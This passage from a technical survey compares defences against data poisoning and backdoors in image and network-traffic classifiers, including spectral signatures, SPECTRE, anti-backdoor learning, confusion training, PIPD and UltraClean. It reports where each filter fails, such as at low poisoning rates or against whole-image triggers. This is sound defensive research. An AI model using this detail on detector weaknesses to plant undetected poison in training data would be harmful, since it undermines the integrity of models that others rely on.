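Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class, since more variation among clean images might have hidden the poison. The filter still removed all the poisoned car images from this class in all eight tests. Simpler measurements worked less well. For example, the lengths of the representation vectors overlapped substantially between clean and poisoned images. Other researchers have since applied spectral signatures to models of program code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

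### SPECTRE and the problem of clean variation

If the clean points in the example instead have a variance of 4 along the second axis, and nothing else changes, the total variance along that axis is about 3.9. This is more than the 2.7 along the first axis, so the detector chooses the second. The poison is as far from the clean data as before, but it differs along the first axis, which the detector no longer measures. Clean points now score about 4 on average and poisoned points about 1, so the filter removes clean examples first.

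*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports that this happens often with real representations. In one test with 125 poisoned images, the spectral-signature filter raised the attack success rate from 63% to 83% because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones.

Their detector, SPECTRE, rescales the data before looking for a direction. The covariance matrix Σ records how much the representations vary along each direction. If the defender knew the mean μ and covariance Σ of the clean data, they could replace each representation *h* with

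*h̃* = Σ^(−1/2) (*h* − μ).

This operation, called whitening, gives the clean data a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, it divides the second coordinate by 2. The poison stays 6 units away along the first axis. That axis now has the greatest total variance, so the detector can find the poison again.

The defender doesn't know the clean covariance and can't reliably calculate it from the suspect set, because the poison increases the variance along the first axis to 2.7. Whitening with that figure would shrink the axis so that every direction had a total variance of exactly 1 and none stood out. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which a small share of extreme points can't change much, just as a few enormous incomes barely change the median income.

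The robust estimator comes with a guarantee if the clean data follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve. But the number of examples it needs grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The representations in these experiments had 4,096 dimensions, whose square is about 17 million, and each class had only 5,000 clean images. So SPECTRE first reduces the representations to *k* dimensions, but this may discard the direction that contains the poison. With *k* fixed at 20, the filter removed 77% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues run the detector for many values of *k* and keep the one that leaves the strongest signature after whitening. This raised the average to 98% and the worst case to 87%.

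Finally, SPECTRE needs a score. A squared projection uses only the top direction, which is too narrow when a strong signature spreads over several directions. In a test with 500 poisoned images and a single trigger, it missed 118 of them. The squared length of *h̃* uses all directions equally and can bury a weak signal in noise. It missed only 3 images in that test, but 22 of 62 in another where the poison was rarer and used three triggers. Hayase and colleagues use a compromise, the quantum entropy score:

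τᵢ = *h̃*ᵢᵀ *Q* *h̃*ᵢ / Tr(*Q*), where *Q* = exp(α(Σ̃ − *I*) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened suspect data, ‖Σ̃‖ is the data's largest variance in any direction, *I* is the identity matrix, and Tr(*Q*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *Q*. The formula gives more weight to directions with more variance than clean data should have. Setting α to 0 weights all directions equally, and a very large α puts almost all the weight on the direction with the most variance. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which in the two-axis example would put about 98% of the weight on the first axis.

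They compared the three detectors on CIFAR-10, using trucks labelled as deer. The table shows the attack success rate after filtering and retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
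| Three different pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Wave pattern | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% |

SPECTRE removed the backdoor each time. It also found every poisoned image in nine tests of clean-label backdoors. In the tests with 125 poisoned images, the other two detectors found at most 28. The robust estimate accounts for much of the gain. Of 125 images with the one-pixel trigger, a version without whitening found none, one with ordinary whitening found 51, and the full method found 124.

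The spectral results look much worse here than in the original paper, where attacks with 250 images mostly failed after filtering. Tran and colleagues used other pairs of classes and often larger marks, which may explain the difference. The clustering baseline also differs slightly from the original method, because Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster to suspect but then removed a fixed number of images from it at random.

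All the filters in this comparison were given the number of poisoned images. SPECTRE also has to identify which class the attacker targeted. It chose correctly in every test where the attack succeeded at least a third of the time, but it always picks the class with the strongest signature, so it would pick one even in a clean dataset. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) later tested backdoors in small synthetic datasets that stand in for larger ones, and found that SPECTRE worked well on some datasets and poorly on others.

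### Nearest neighbours for clean-label poison

Some targeted attacks don't use a trigger. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies clean-label attacks in which the attacker wants the model to mistake one photo of a plane for a frog. The poisoned images look like frogs and are labeled "frog", but small changes to their pixels give them representations close to that of the plane. A model trained on them may extend the region it classifies as frogs far enough to include the plane.

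This leaves a mismatch that a filter can find, because most of the poisoned frogs' neighbours are planes. For each training example, the deep *k*-nearest-neighbours filter finds the *k* examples with the closest representations, and removes the training example if its label isn't the most common among them. The previous section's comparison included a filter with a similar rule, but that filter didn't specifically use a network's representations.

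If *k* is too small, poisoned examples can make up most of a poisoned example's neighbours. Suppose there are 5 poisoned frogs and *k* is 3. A poisoned frog's three nearest neighbours might all be poisoned frogs, so the filter would keep it. With *k* at 10, at most 4 of its neighbours can be poisoned, which leaves at least 6 others. If those are planes, the filter removes the frog. In general, *k* should be more than twice the number of poisoned examples. The defender doesn't know that number but can choose a large *k*. If *k* is much larger than the classes, however, clean examples end up with too many neighbours from other classes. Peri and colleagues recommend setting *k* to one to two times the size of the largest class.

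The filter was tested on two attacks against CIFAR-10 classifiers. In the first, the poisoned images all lie close to the target's representation, and the filter removed 799 of 800 along with 0.6% of the clean images. In the second, the poisoned images surround the target's representation, and the filter removed all 510 along with 4.3% of the clean images. No attack succeeded after filtering. Filtering by distance to the class centroid, measured in the same representations, removed only 395 of the 800 poisoned images in the first test. In the second, it removed 509 of 510 but also 9.1% of the clean images.

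These results depend on networks that had already been trained on clean data and were exposed to poisoned data only during fine-tuning. A defender who downloads a trustworthy pretrained network may have the same advantage, but one who trains from scratch on suspect data does not.

The filter also needs enough clean examples of the target's true class to outvote the poison. In tests where that class had less than about 70% as many examples as the others, the filter let more attacks through. Peri and colleagues largely fixed this by duplicating the small class's examples until the classes were equal in size. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduced a stronger clean-label attack, found that most of the poison went undetected when it outnumbered the target's class. With a large enough *k*, the filter stopped the attack, but more than half of the images it discarded were clean.

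### Combining detectors on medical images

Activation clustering and spectral signatures measure different things, so combining them might lead to fewer mistakes. Tamang (2026) tested this in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, using small chest X-rays from the PneumoniaMNIST dataset and images from CIFAR-10. The attack was simple: it added a bright square to the corner of an image and gave the image a false label.

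Tamang converts each spectral score into a rank between 0 and 1 within its class. The clustering result is a flag that equals 1 if the example is in the smaller cluster and that cluster holds at most 35% of the class, and 0 otherwise. The combined score is the average of the rank and the flag.

The table gives averages over five training runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Clustering gives only a yes or no for each example, so the table shows its true positive rate instead.

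| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Spectral AUROC | Clustering TPR | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, the combined score beat the spectral score at every rate. Tamang doesn't claim that it beat clustering, which was already close to perfect. Part of the spectral method's weakness comes from ranking within each class, because the highest-scoring X-rays in a clean class then rank as high as those in a poisoned class. Even if every poisoned X-ray outscored every clean one in its class, the AUROC at the 10% rate would be only about 0.90, which is close to the measured value.

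Tamang also tried a stricter rule that flags an example only if both detectors agree, with the spectral detector flagging the top 10% of each class. This rule can never find more poison than either detector alone. In the one run for which Tamang reports the result, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned X-rays with 100% precision, so requiring agreement couldn't improve precision, and it cut the number found to 145, or 61.7%. The 10% cut-off seems to be responsible, because the attacked class contained 1,449 images and the spectral detector could flag only about 145 of them, however well it ranked them.

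At the 10% rate on CIFAR-10, both detectors failed, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered test images. Poisoning 10% of the whole dataset put 5,000 poisoned images into a class that had 5,000 clean ones, so half of that class was poisoned. If the class split evenly, both clusters would exceed the 35% limit, which probably explains why clustering flagged nothing, though Tamang didn't check how the clusters had formed.

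Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral method failed, but the scoring formula suggests a cause. The score measures squared distance from the class average, and when half the class is poisoned, that average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups. In the earlier example, 50 clean points at (0, 0) and 50 poisoned points at (6, 0) would average (3, 0), and both groups would score about 10. The poisoned group would be easy to see on a plot, but the scores wouldn't show which group it was.

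The size rule also caused false alarms. In five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data that differed only in their random seeds, clustering flagged 3.5% and 3.0% of the images in two runs and none in the other three. Tamang doesn't know the cause, but some clean classes may have split unevenly enough for the smaller cluster to fall under the limit. The 30/70 splits that Chen and colleagues found in clean digit classes would have done so.

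## Can poison be found by how a model learns it?

Detectors that use representations inspect a trial model after it has finished training. A defender can also watch how the model learns each example, or change the training so that poison stands out. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue for changing the training in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. They point out that the attacker has no influence after handing over the data, while the defender controls everything about the trial model and doesn't need it to be accurate.

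### Poison that a model learns too quickly

A network usually passes over its training set many times, and each pass is called an epoch. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tracked the training loss of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images under nine backdoor attacks, with 10% of the data poisoned. Under every attack, the average loss of the poisoned images fell much faster in the first few epochs than that of the clean images. For six of the attacks, the poisoned images' average loss was almost zero after two epochs.

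The likely reason is that a trigger offers a shortcut, as the grey pixel did for planes labelled "bird". Real birds vary in shape, colour and pose, so a network needs longer to learn what they have in common. Li and colleagues think attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that was hard to learn would work less often or need more poisoned examples. According to the survey by Wu and colleagues, Tang and colleagues similarly found that the shallow layers of a network learn backdoors quickly, so they added a "honeypot" to confine the backdoor to those layers.

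The loss score described earlier treats a high loss as suspicious. Here a low loss is suspicious, provided that it comes early. But ranking images by loss is not enough on its own, because the network soon learns many clean images too. In a test with the BadNets attack, only 26% of the images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs were poisoned, and picking images at random would have given about 10%. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) therefore stops the loss of clean images from falling so far:

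1. For the first 20 epochs, train on the suspect set with the modified loss sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ. Here ℓ is an example's ordinary loss and γ is a fixed level, set to 0.5. Training lowers the loss as usual while it is above γ, but pushes it back up when it falls below.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train on the full set for another 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, lower the loss on most of the data but raise it on the examples from step 2, so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and its class.

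The modified loss function keeps the loss on most clean images near γ, while the loss on poisoned images falls quickly to well below it. With this change, all the images set aside in the BadNets test were poisoned. ABL needs no trusted data, and the isolation step took about four minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 40 for normal training.

However, ABL is not quite a filter. If 10% of the data is poisoned, setting aside 1% finds at most a tenth of the poison. When Li and colleagues deleted those examples and retrained from scratch, the BadNets attack still succeeded every time. Unlearning them instead reduced its success rate to 3%. Deleting 20% of the data and retraining reduced it to 11%.

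Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. It was less effective against triggers that cover the whole image. An attack that blends a pattern into each picture still succeeded 16% of the time on CIFAR-10 and more than 20% on two other datasets. Li and colleagues suspect that such patterns look like natural background variation found in some clean images.

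ABL fails when the network doesn't learn the poison unusually fast. Qi and colleagues retested it on CIFAR-10 against 11 attacks, choosing the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. Five of the attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time despite ABL. In three of these, the trigger doesn't always come with the attacker's label, so the network has no simple shortcut to learn and takes longer to fit the poison.

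The low poisoning rates probably also contributed, because the network sees a rare trigger less often. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, tested ABL against one of the same three attacks with 5% of the data poisoned. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the test by Qi and colleagues. A defense that relies on early loss may therefore work against heavy poisoning but miss a small amount of the same poison.

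### Stopping the model from learning clean data

Instead of relying on clean images being slower to learn, a defender can prevent the model from learning them. Qi and colleagues do this with confusion training, which is in effect a second poisoning attack, carried out by the defender:

1. Train a trial model on the suspect set in the usual way.
2. Continue training it on the suspect set together with trusted images that have random wrong labels. Choose new wrong labels at every step, so that the model can't memorise them.
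3. Drop the suspect examples with the highest loss and repeat step 2 on the rest. After several rounds, poison makes up a much larger share of what is left.
4. Go back to the full suspect set and flag the examples whose labels the model still predicts.

In step 2, the training loss is

[ℓ(suspect examples) + (λ − 1) × ℓ(trusted examples with wrong labels)] / λ,

where λ is greater than 2, so the wrong labels have more weight than the suspect data.

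Suppose again that the poison is planes with a grey pixel, labelled "bird". Training on trusted birds labelled "frog", then "truck", then "ship" stops the model from connecting the look of a bird with any label. But none of the trusted images contains the grey pixel, so the link between the pixel and "bird" remains. By the end, the model gets ordinary birds wrong but still labels the poisoned planes as birds.

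The method assumes that a model can learn the trigger without learning the normal features, and that the trusted images are free of triggers and broadly similar to the clean part of the suspect data. The trusted images don't need labels, because the trial model from step 1 can supply them. Some of its labels will be mistaken, but they are only used to ensure that the random labels are wrong.

With 2,000 trusted images, or 4% of the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, confusion training found at least 96% of the poison from each of the 11 attacks. Its false positive rate was at most 3.5%. On GTSRB, a dataset of road signs, it found at least 94% of the poison from nine attacks. No attack succeeded more than 5% of the time after filtering and retraining. When the two datasets contained no poison, the filter removed 2.2% and 3.3% of the images.

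The main drawback of using fewer trusted images was that the filter removed more clean data. With 250 trusted images, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 2% to 21%, depending on the attack, and the lowest true positive rate was 84%. Even so, networks trained on the remaining images were more than 91% accurate, compared with about 94% without a filter.

Confusion training also depends on the trial model's design. It was stable with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which Qi and colleagues think are harder to train. A defender can still use any design for the final model, since only the trial model has to suit the method.

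ASSET also uses trusted data, but trains a model to behave in opposite ways on the trusted and suspect sets, for example by lowering the loss on one and raising it on the other. Clean examples in the suspect set resemble the trusted ones, so the two effects largely cancel out for them. Poisoned examples have no counterpart in the trusted set, so their loss should stand out.

*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) proposes a method that needs no trusted data. The defender makes small changes to the inputs to identify examples that are probably clean. The model then unlearns those examples and trains again on the rest, which strengthens the backdoor and makes the poisoned examples easier to separate from the clean ones.

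### Improving a rough first guess

PIPD, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper, uses early loss only to get started. It then looks for the parts of the network that respond to the trigger:

1. Train a trial model with ABL's modified loss. Treat the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as probable poison and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean.
2. In each layer, find the channels that best separate these two groups. A channel is one of the many features that a layer measures, such as the presence of a certain texture.
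3. For every example in the suspect set, add up its activations in those channels.
4. Split the examples into two groups according to these sums.
5. Add the new low-scoring group to the probably clean examples and repeat steps 2 to 4, for eight rounds in total.

To compare channels, PIPD calculates

*d* = (highest activation among the probable poison) − (μ + 3σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's activations on the probably clean examples. If a channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean images but reaches 10 on one probable poison, then *d* is 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. Each round adds more examples to the clean group, so the estimates of μ and σ improve.

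One round was often not enough. With 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the BadNets attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time after one round, but only 0.5% of the time after two. The success rate of an attack using a blended pattern took three rounds to fall below 1%.

The table gives the true positive rate and then the false positive rate on CIFAR-10. The ABL and PIPD figures come from one test by Chen and colleagues, mostly with 5% poison. In that test, ABL flagged roughly 5% of the data instead of its usual 1%. The confusion training figures come from Qi and colleagues, who used lower poisoning rates and 2,000 trusted images.

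| Attack | ABL | PIPD | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 94.8% / 0.7% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 1.0% |
| Blended pattern | 87.7% / 0.6% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 1.6% |
| Trojan (optimised patch) | 88.4% / 2.2% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 1.8% |
| Dynamic (trigger differs by image) | 93.0% / 1.4% | 100% / 0% | 99.8% / 1.4% |
| SIG (wave pattern, clean-label) | 90.6% / 0.5% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.3% |
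| CL (patch, clean-label) | 92.5% / 1.4% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.7% |
| Refool (reflection) | 87.5% / 0.7% | 99.7% / 0.4% | not tested |

PIPD's results are close to perfect and don't depend on an accurate first guess. When Chen and colleagues filled 80% of the "probable poison" group with clean images, PIPD still found more than 99.7% of the poison from each of five attacks. It helps that PIPD uses the highest activation instead of the average, because a few poisoned images in the group are then enough to reveal the right channels.

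But the first guess has to contain some poison. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, at most a tenth of the group could be poisoned, a smaller share than in any of these tests. If the network learns the attack slowly, the group might contain none. Chen and colleagues also assume the defender already knows the dataset contains poison. Like activation clustering, PIPD always splits the data in two, so it would probably remove harmless images from a clean dataset.

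### Checking whether a prediction survives smoothing

UltraClean is a detector that tests how strongly a trial model reacts when image-cleaning software smooths a picture. A trigger adds pixels that don't belong to the scene, much as noise does. Smoothing may change these pixels only slightly, but the difference can grow as it passes through the layers of the network. Zhao and Lao, in *UltraClean*, use this effect as follows:

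1. Train a trial model on the suspect set, which gives it the backdoor.
2. Make two smoothed copies of each image. One replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels from similar-looking areas, and the other with the median of its neighbours.
3. Give all three versions to the model, which returns a list of class probabilities for each.
4. Calculate the score *s* = ‖*v* − *v*₁‖₁ + ‖*v* − *v*₂‖₁. Here *v* is the list for the original, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the lists for the copies, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences.
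5. Remove a fixed share of the images, starting with the highest scores, and train the final model on the rest.

If smoothing a poisoned image of a plane weakens its trigger, the model's answer may change from "bird" to "plane", and the image gets a high score. The model should still classify an ordinary image of a bird as "bird" after smoothing.

UltraClean needs no trusted data, but it can discard a lot of clean data. In tests with four kinds of mislabelled poison on CIFAR-10, it removed 30% of the dataset, including between 94.4% and 99.8% of the poisoned images. No attack then succeeded more than 3.1% of the time.

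The next table covers clean-label attacks. Zhao and Lao don't report false positive rates, so those in the table are derived from the share removed and the poisoning rates. The poisoning rates were about 3% for the road signs, 4% for CIFAR-10 and 0.04% for ImageNet, which has more than a million photos.

| Attack and dataset | Share removed | True positive rate | False positive rate | Attack success, unfiltered | Attack success, filtered |
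|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, road signs | 10% | 9.5% | 10.0% | 51.5% | 40.1% |
| SIG, road signs | 30% | 39.9% | 29.7% | 51.5% | 1.9% |
| CL, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 88.8% | 6.7% | 100% | 75.0% |
| CL, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 94.7% | 16.9% | 100% | 52.9% |
| CL, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 97.4% | 27.2% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Hidden trigger, ImageNet | 1% | 57.3% | 1.0% | 48.0% | 9.2% |
| Hidden trigger, ImageNet | 4% | 83.5% | 4.0% | 48.0% | 0.0% |

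The detector was hardly better than chance against SIG. SIG's trigger is a smooth wave across the whole image, which may survive smoothing. The attack still almost stopped working at 30%, when 89 of the 148 poisoned images were still in the training set. This is harder to explain, but the remaining images may have been too few, or the filter may have caught the most effective ones. The filter also reduced accuracy on ordinary road signs from 95.5% to 88.5%.

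The CL attack can work with very little poison. After the filter removed 20% of CIFAR-10, only about 107 of the 2,000 poisoned images were left, but the attack still succeeded more than half of the time. The ImageNet result is more encouraging. The whole set had just 400 poisoned images, and discarding 1% of the data stopped most of the attacks.

### Poison that a model learns late

Attacks that aim to reduce overall accuracy don't use a trigger, so the model may have no shortcut to learn quickly. A handwritten four labelled "zero" conflicts with the correctly labelled fours, and a model tends to fit such exceptions only after learning the general pattern.

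Razmi and Xiong (2021), in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*, look for this kind of poison. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the input from the code. After training on ordinary images, it reconstructs similar images well and unusual ones poorly. But an ordinary four looks the same whatever its label says, so reconstruction alone can't expose a flipped label. The classification autoencoder, CAE, therefore adds a classifier that predicts the label from the code. Its suspicion score is

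error = α × (reconstruction error) + (1 − α) × (classification loss).

Razmi and Xiong set α to 0.66, which gives reconstruction about twice the weight of classification. They then fit a two-component mixture model to the scores and remove the group with the higher errors, so the defender doesn't have to choose a threshold or guess the poisoning rate.

CAE needs clean training data, but its variant CAE+ trains on the suspect set. CAE+ uses two networks because the classifier learns faster than the part that reconstructs images. One is an autoencoder that only reconstructs images and trains for 300 epochs. The other is a CAE that trains for only 100 epochs, so that its classifier doesn't start to fit the false labels. CAE+ scores each image by combining the first network's reconstruction error with the second's classification loss.

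CAE+ thus relies on the model learning poison late, while ABL relies on the model learning it early. Both can work, because a trigger gives the model a consistent rule that it can learn quickly, whereas a flipped label takes longer to learn because it contradicts the rule that other examples follow. A defender who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect therefore can't treat early or late learning as a general sign of poison.

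Razmi and Xiong tested CAE+ on two-class tasks, using poison designed to mislead an SVM. They tried flipped labels, altered images with correct labels, and altered images with flipped labels. On handwritten fours and zeros, with poisoning rates up to 10%, the SVM's accuracy after filtering was almost the same as the 99% it reached on clean data. The filter missed many of the altered images with correct labels, but most of those had barely changed and did little harm.

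Razmi and Xiong write in their summary that CAE+ works when up to 30% of its training data is poisoned. This figure comes from one task, telling planes from cars in CIFAR-10, where the SVM was only 73% accurate to begin with. On the other datasets, the highest poisoning rate was 10%. They didn't test backdoors. An autoencoder trained on many images with the same trigger might learn to reconstruct the trigger, and a classifier that had learned the backdoor would have a low loss on those images.

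### How the methods compare

| Method | Trusted data | Training before the final model | Poison tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | None | None, since the same run produces the final model | Backdoors, including clean-label |
| Confusion training | 2,000 images by default, 250 at a cost | One normal run and several rounds of confusion | Backdoors, including clean-label |
| CAE | A clean training set | One autoencoder | Flipped labels and optimised poison |
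| CAE+ | None | Two autoencoders | Flipped labels and optimised poison |
| PIPD | None | One run of 200 epochs, then 20 more to produce the final model | Backdoors, including clean-label |
| UltraClean | None | One normal run | Backdoors, including clean-label |

Qi and colleagues made the broadest comparison under one protocol, covering ABL, confusion training and two of the detectors that use representations. They count a defence as successful if the attack works less than 20% of the time after the defence is applied. The table shows how many attacks each defence stopped by that standard.

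| Defence | CIFAR-10 (11 attacks) | Road signs (9 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| ABL | 4 | 3 |
| Spectral signatures | 5 | 6 |
| SPECTRE | 11 | 4 |
| Confusion training | 11 | 9 |

SPECTRE matched confusion training on CIFAR-10 but failed against most attacks on the road signs, so a defence that works well on one dataset may not work well on another. Qi and colleagues were also testing their own method, which used trusted images that ABL doesn't use.

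Confusion training may have weaknesses that these tests didn't reveal. In the 2026 comparison published with SCR, a detector called CT missed one attack completely. CT is probably confusion training, since Qi and colleagues use that abbreviation for it. PIPD's near-perfect figures come from its own developers, as do the figures for UltraClean and CAE+, and an independent test with new attacks could reveal similar weaknesses.

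## Why does the choice of features decide what a filter can see?

A detector can only react to differences in the features it measures. Tran and colleagues' spectral detector, for example, found poison in a network's representations but not in raw pixels. Measuring everything can also make poison harder to find, because features unrelated to the poison still vary from one example to the next, and with enough of them this variation hides the few features that matter.

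### How irrelevant features drown the signal

Suppose a detector scores each example by its squared distance from the centre of the clean data. Each example has *d* independent features, and on clean data each feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is then a sum of *d* squared values. Each has mean 1 and variance 2, and the variances of independent values add, so clean scores have mean *d* and standard deviation √(2*d*).

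Suppose that poisoned examples are 3 units higher than clean ones on each of 4 features and look like clean ones on all the others. This adds 4 × 3² = 36 to their average score, however many other features there are. With 1,100 features, the standard deviation of the clean scores is √2,200, or about 47, so the poisoned examples average only about 0.8 standard deviations above the clean ones. If the detector measures just the 4 relevant features, the standard deviation is √8, or about 2.8, and the difference is about 12.7 standard deviations.

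The last column of the table shows how much poison the filter finds if the defender sets the threshold to remove 1% of clean examples.

| Features measured | Standard deviation of clean scores | Poison's shift, in standard deviations | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 99.6% |
| 16 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 95% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 2.5 | 49% |
| 1,100 | 46.9 | 0.8 | 6% |

The poison is equally abnormal in every row. With all 1,100 features, the filter finds 6% of the poison, while removing examples at random would find 1%. This detector would probably do worse on real data, because correlations between features increase the spread of the clean scores, and so do features with occasional extreme values, such as the number of bytes in a network connection.

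The table also suggests that a few unnecessary features do little harm. A defender who isn't sure which 4 features matter could keep 16 and still find most of the poison, as long as the right 4 are among them. The threshold would have to change, though, because the average clean score is 4 in the first row and 1,100 in the last. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) warn in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* that distances aren't comparable between spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

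Zimek and colleagues argue that irrelevant features cause this problem, though people often blame high dimension itself. If an outlier differs from the other points in every feature, adding features makes it easier to find. Suppose the poison is only half a unit higher than clean data on each feature. With 4 features, this adds 1 to the average score, or about 0.35 standard deviations. With 1,100 features shifted by the same amount, it adds 275, or about 5.9 standard deviations. So a defender shouldn't discard features just because there are many of them, since detection depends on how many the poison changes.

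### What happens when researchers add noise

*ADBench* (2022), a benchmark of anomaly detectors, tests this effect by adding up to 50% more features, all random noise, to ordinary anomaly-detection datasets. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) reuses the test and reports that detectors that work without labels lost up to about 10% of their AUROC at the highest noise level.

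The calculation above suggests why this loss is fairly small. Increasing the number of features by half multiplies √(2*d*) by about 1.22, so an anomaly that stood out by 5 standard deviations would still stand out by about 4. Security data can be far noisier. If 4 of 1,100 features are relevant, there are 274 irrelevant features for each relevant one.

*ADGym* (2023) compares different ways of building a deep-learning detector. When it added 30% more features as noise, performance dropped noticeably across the designs, and cutting the noise to 10% helped only slightly. The designs also performed more alike with noise, which suggests that a defender can't avoid the problem just by choosing a different design.

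In *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Irrelevant Features* (2023), Freytsis, Perelstein and San studied a harder case using simulated particle collisions. Only about 760 of roughly 250,000 training events came from a hypothetical new particle, so the data was about as imbalanced as a training set with rare poison. Each event had 4 useful features, and they added 0, 4 or 16 noise features. They trained classifiers to compare events from the range of masses where the particle would appear with events from just outside it.

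Without noise features, a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees performed about equally well. When noise features far outnumbered the useful ones, the neural network became practically useless, while the trees held up much better. With 16 noise features, the trees still reached an average maximum of about 7 on the measure Freytsis and colleagues use, which is the true positive rate divided by the square root of the false positive rate. Retuning the trees for the noisier data recovered much of the original performance.

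Decision trees resist noise because they select features as they learn. At each step, a tree splits the data on the single feature that most reduces its error, which is rarely a noise feature. Adding up how much each feature reduced the error gives a ranking by importance. In the test with 16 noise features, all the useful features ranked above the noise. However, Freytsis and colleagues caution that such rankings mean little when features are strongly correlated, because their individual effects are then hard to separate.

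### Relevant to what?

A supervised model learns from labels which features matter. An anomaly detector usually has no labels marking which examples are anomalous, so choosing the features is the only way its user can define the task, as Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) write in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*. A detector that measures the length and sending time of emails will look for unusual lengths and sending times, whether or not these are related to poisoning.

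Emmott and colleagues think irrelevant features are an even greater problem for anomaly detection than for supervised learning. Each additional feature gives a clean example another chance to have an extreme value. With 100 independent features, about 63% of clean examples fall among the most extreme 1% on at least one feature, compared with 1% of them when there is a single feature.

They also point out that someone who knew which features revealed the anomalies could use a simple rule instead of an anomaly detector. A defender who knew the trigger, for example, could just search for it. In practice, the defender doesn't know the trigger and has to guess where an attacker would hide one.

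Guessing which features matter can also fail when each is judged alone. *AIDA* (2022) describes an outlier that is unusual only in its combination of three particular features. Its distances to other points look ordinary when many more features are included. Plotting only one or two of the three doesn't reveal it either, and may make them seem irrelevant. Detecting different outliers may also require different features, as Zimek and colleagues note, so a selection that exposes one attack may hide another.

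### Selecting features and projecting onto directions

A defender can reduce the number of features by selection or projection. Selection keeps some of the original columns and drops the rest. Projection calculates new features, each a weighted sum of the old ones. The slab score described earlier is the simplest projection, since it turns each example into a single number, its position along the line between the two class averages.

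Projecting onto the right direction also solves the problem in the first example. The best direction gives equal weight to the 4 relevant features and none to the others. The poison is √36 = 6 units away from the clean average along this direction, while clean examples have a standard deviation of 1. But the poison would typically be only about 0.18 units away along a direction chosen at random from the 1,100-dimensional space, which is too little to separate it from clean examples.

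Projection works better than selection when the signal is spread thinly over many features. If the poison is half a unit higher on all 1,100 features, it is 0.5 × √1,100, or about 16.6, units away along the best direction. Keeping any 4 of the features would leave a distance of only 1. But selected features are easier to interpret. An analyst can judge whether a value for "number of external addresses contacted" is plausible, which is much harder to do for a weighted sum of 1,100 measurements.

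The defender also needs a way to find the direction. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE look for it in the variation of a trained network's representations, which worked well in many of the image experiments. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) tested both on a small neural network that detects botnet traffic (traffic from computers that an attacker controls remotely). With 714 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data, spectral signatures found an average of 4.8 in the 1,000 examples it removed, while removing 1,000 at random would have found about 5.

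At a poisoning rate of 5%, spectral signatures found 54 poisoned examples in 1,000, where chance would give 50. SPECTRE did slightly better at this rate, finding 32 in 400 where chance would give 20, but it usually failed to finish when it had to remove more. Activation clustering did not identify the poison at any rate from 0.1% to 5%. Severi and colleagues think small, fully connected networks represent data differently from the convolutional networks normally used for images, so methods developed for images may not work on them.

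### A filter that selects a few features

Severi and colleagues designed a filter for clean-label backdoors in security data. The attacker adds a trigger to some benign traffic so that malicious traffic with the same trigger will pass as benign. This puts all the poison in the benign class, so the filter only has to search there.

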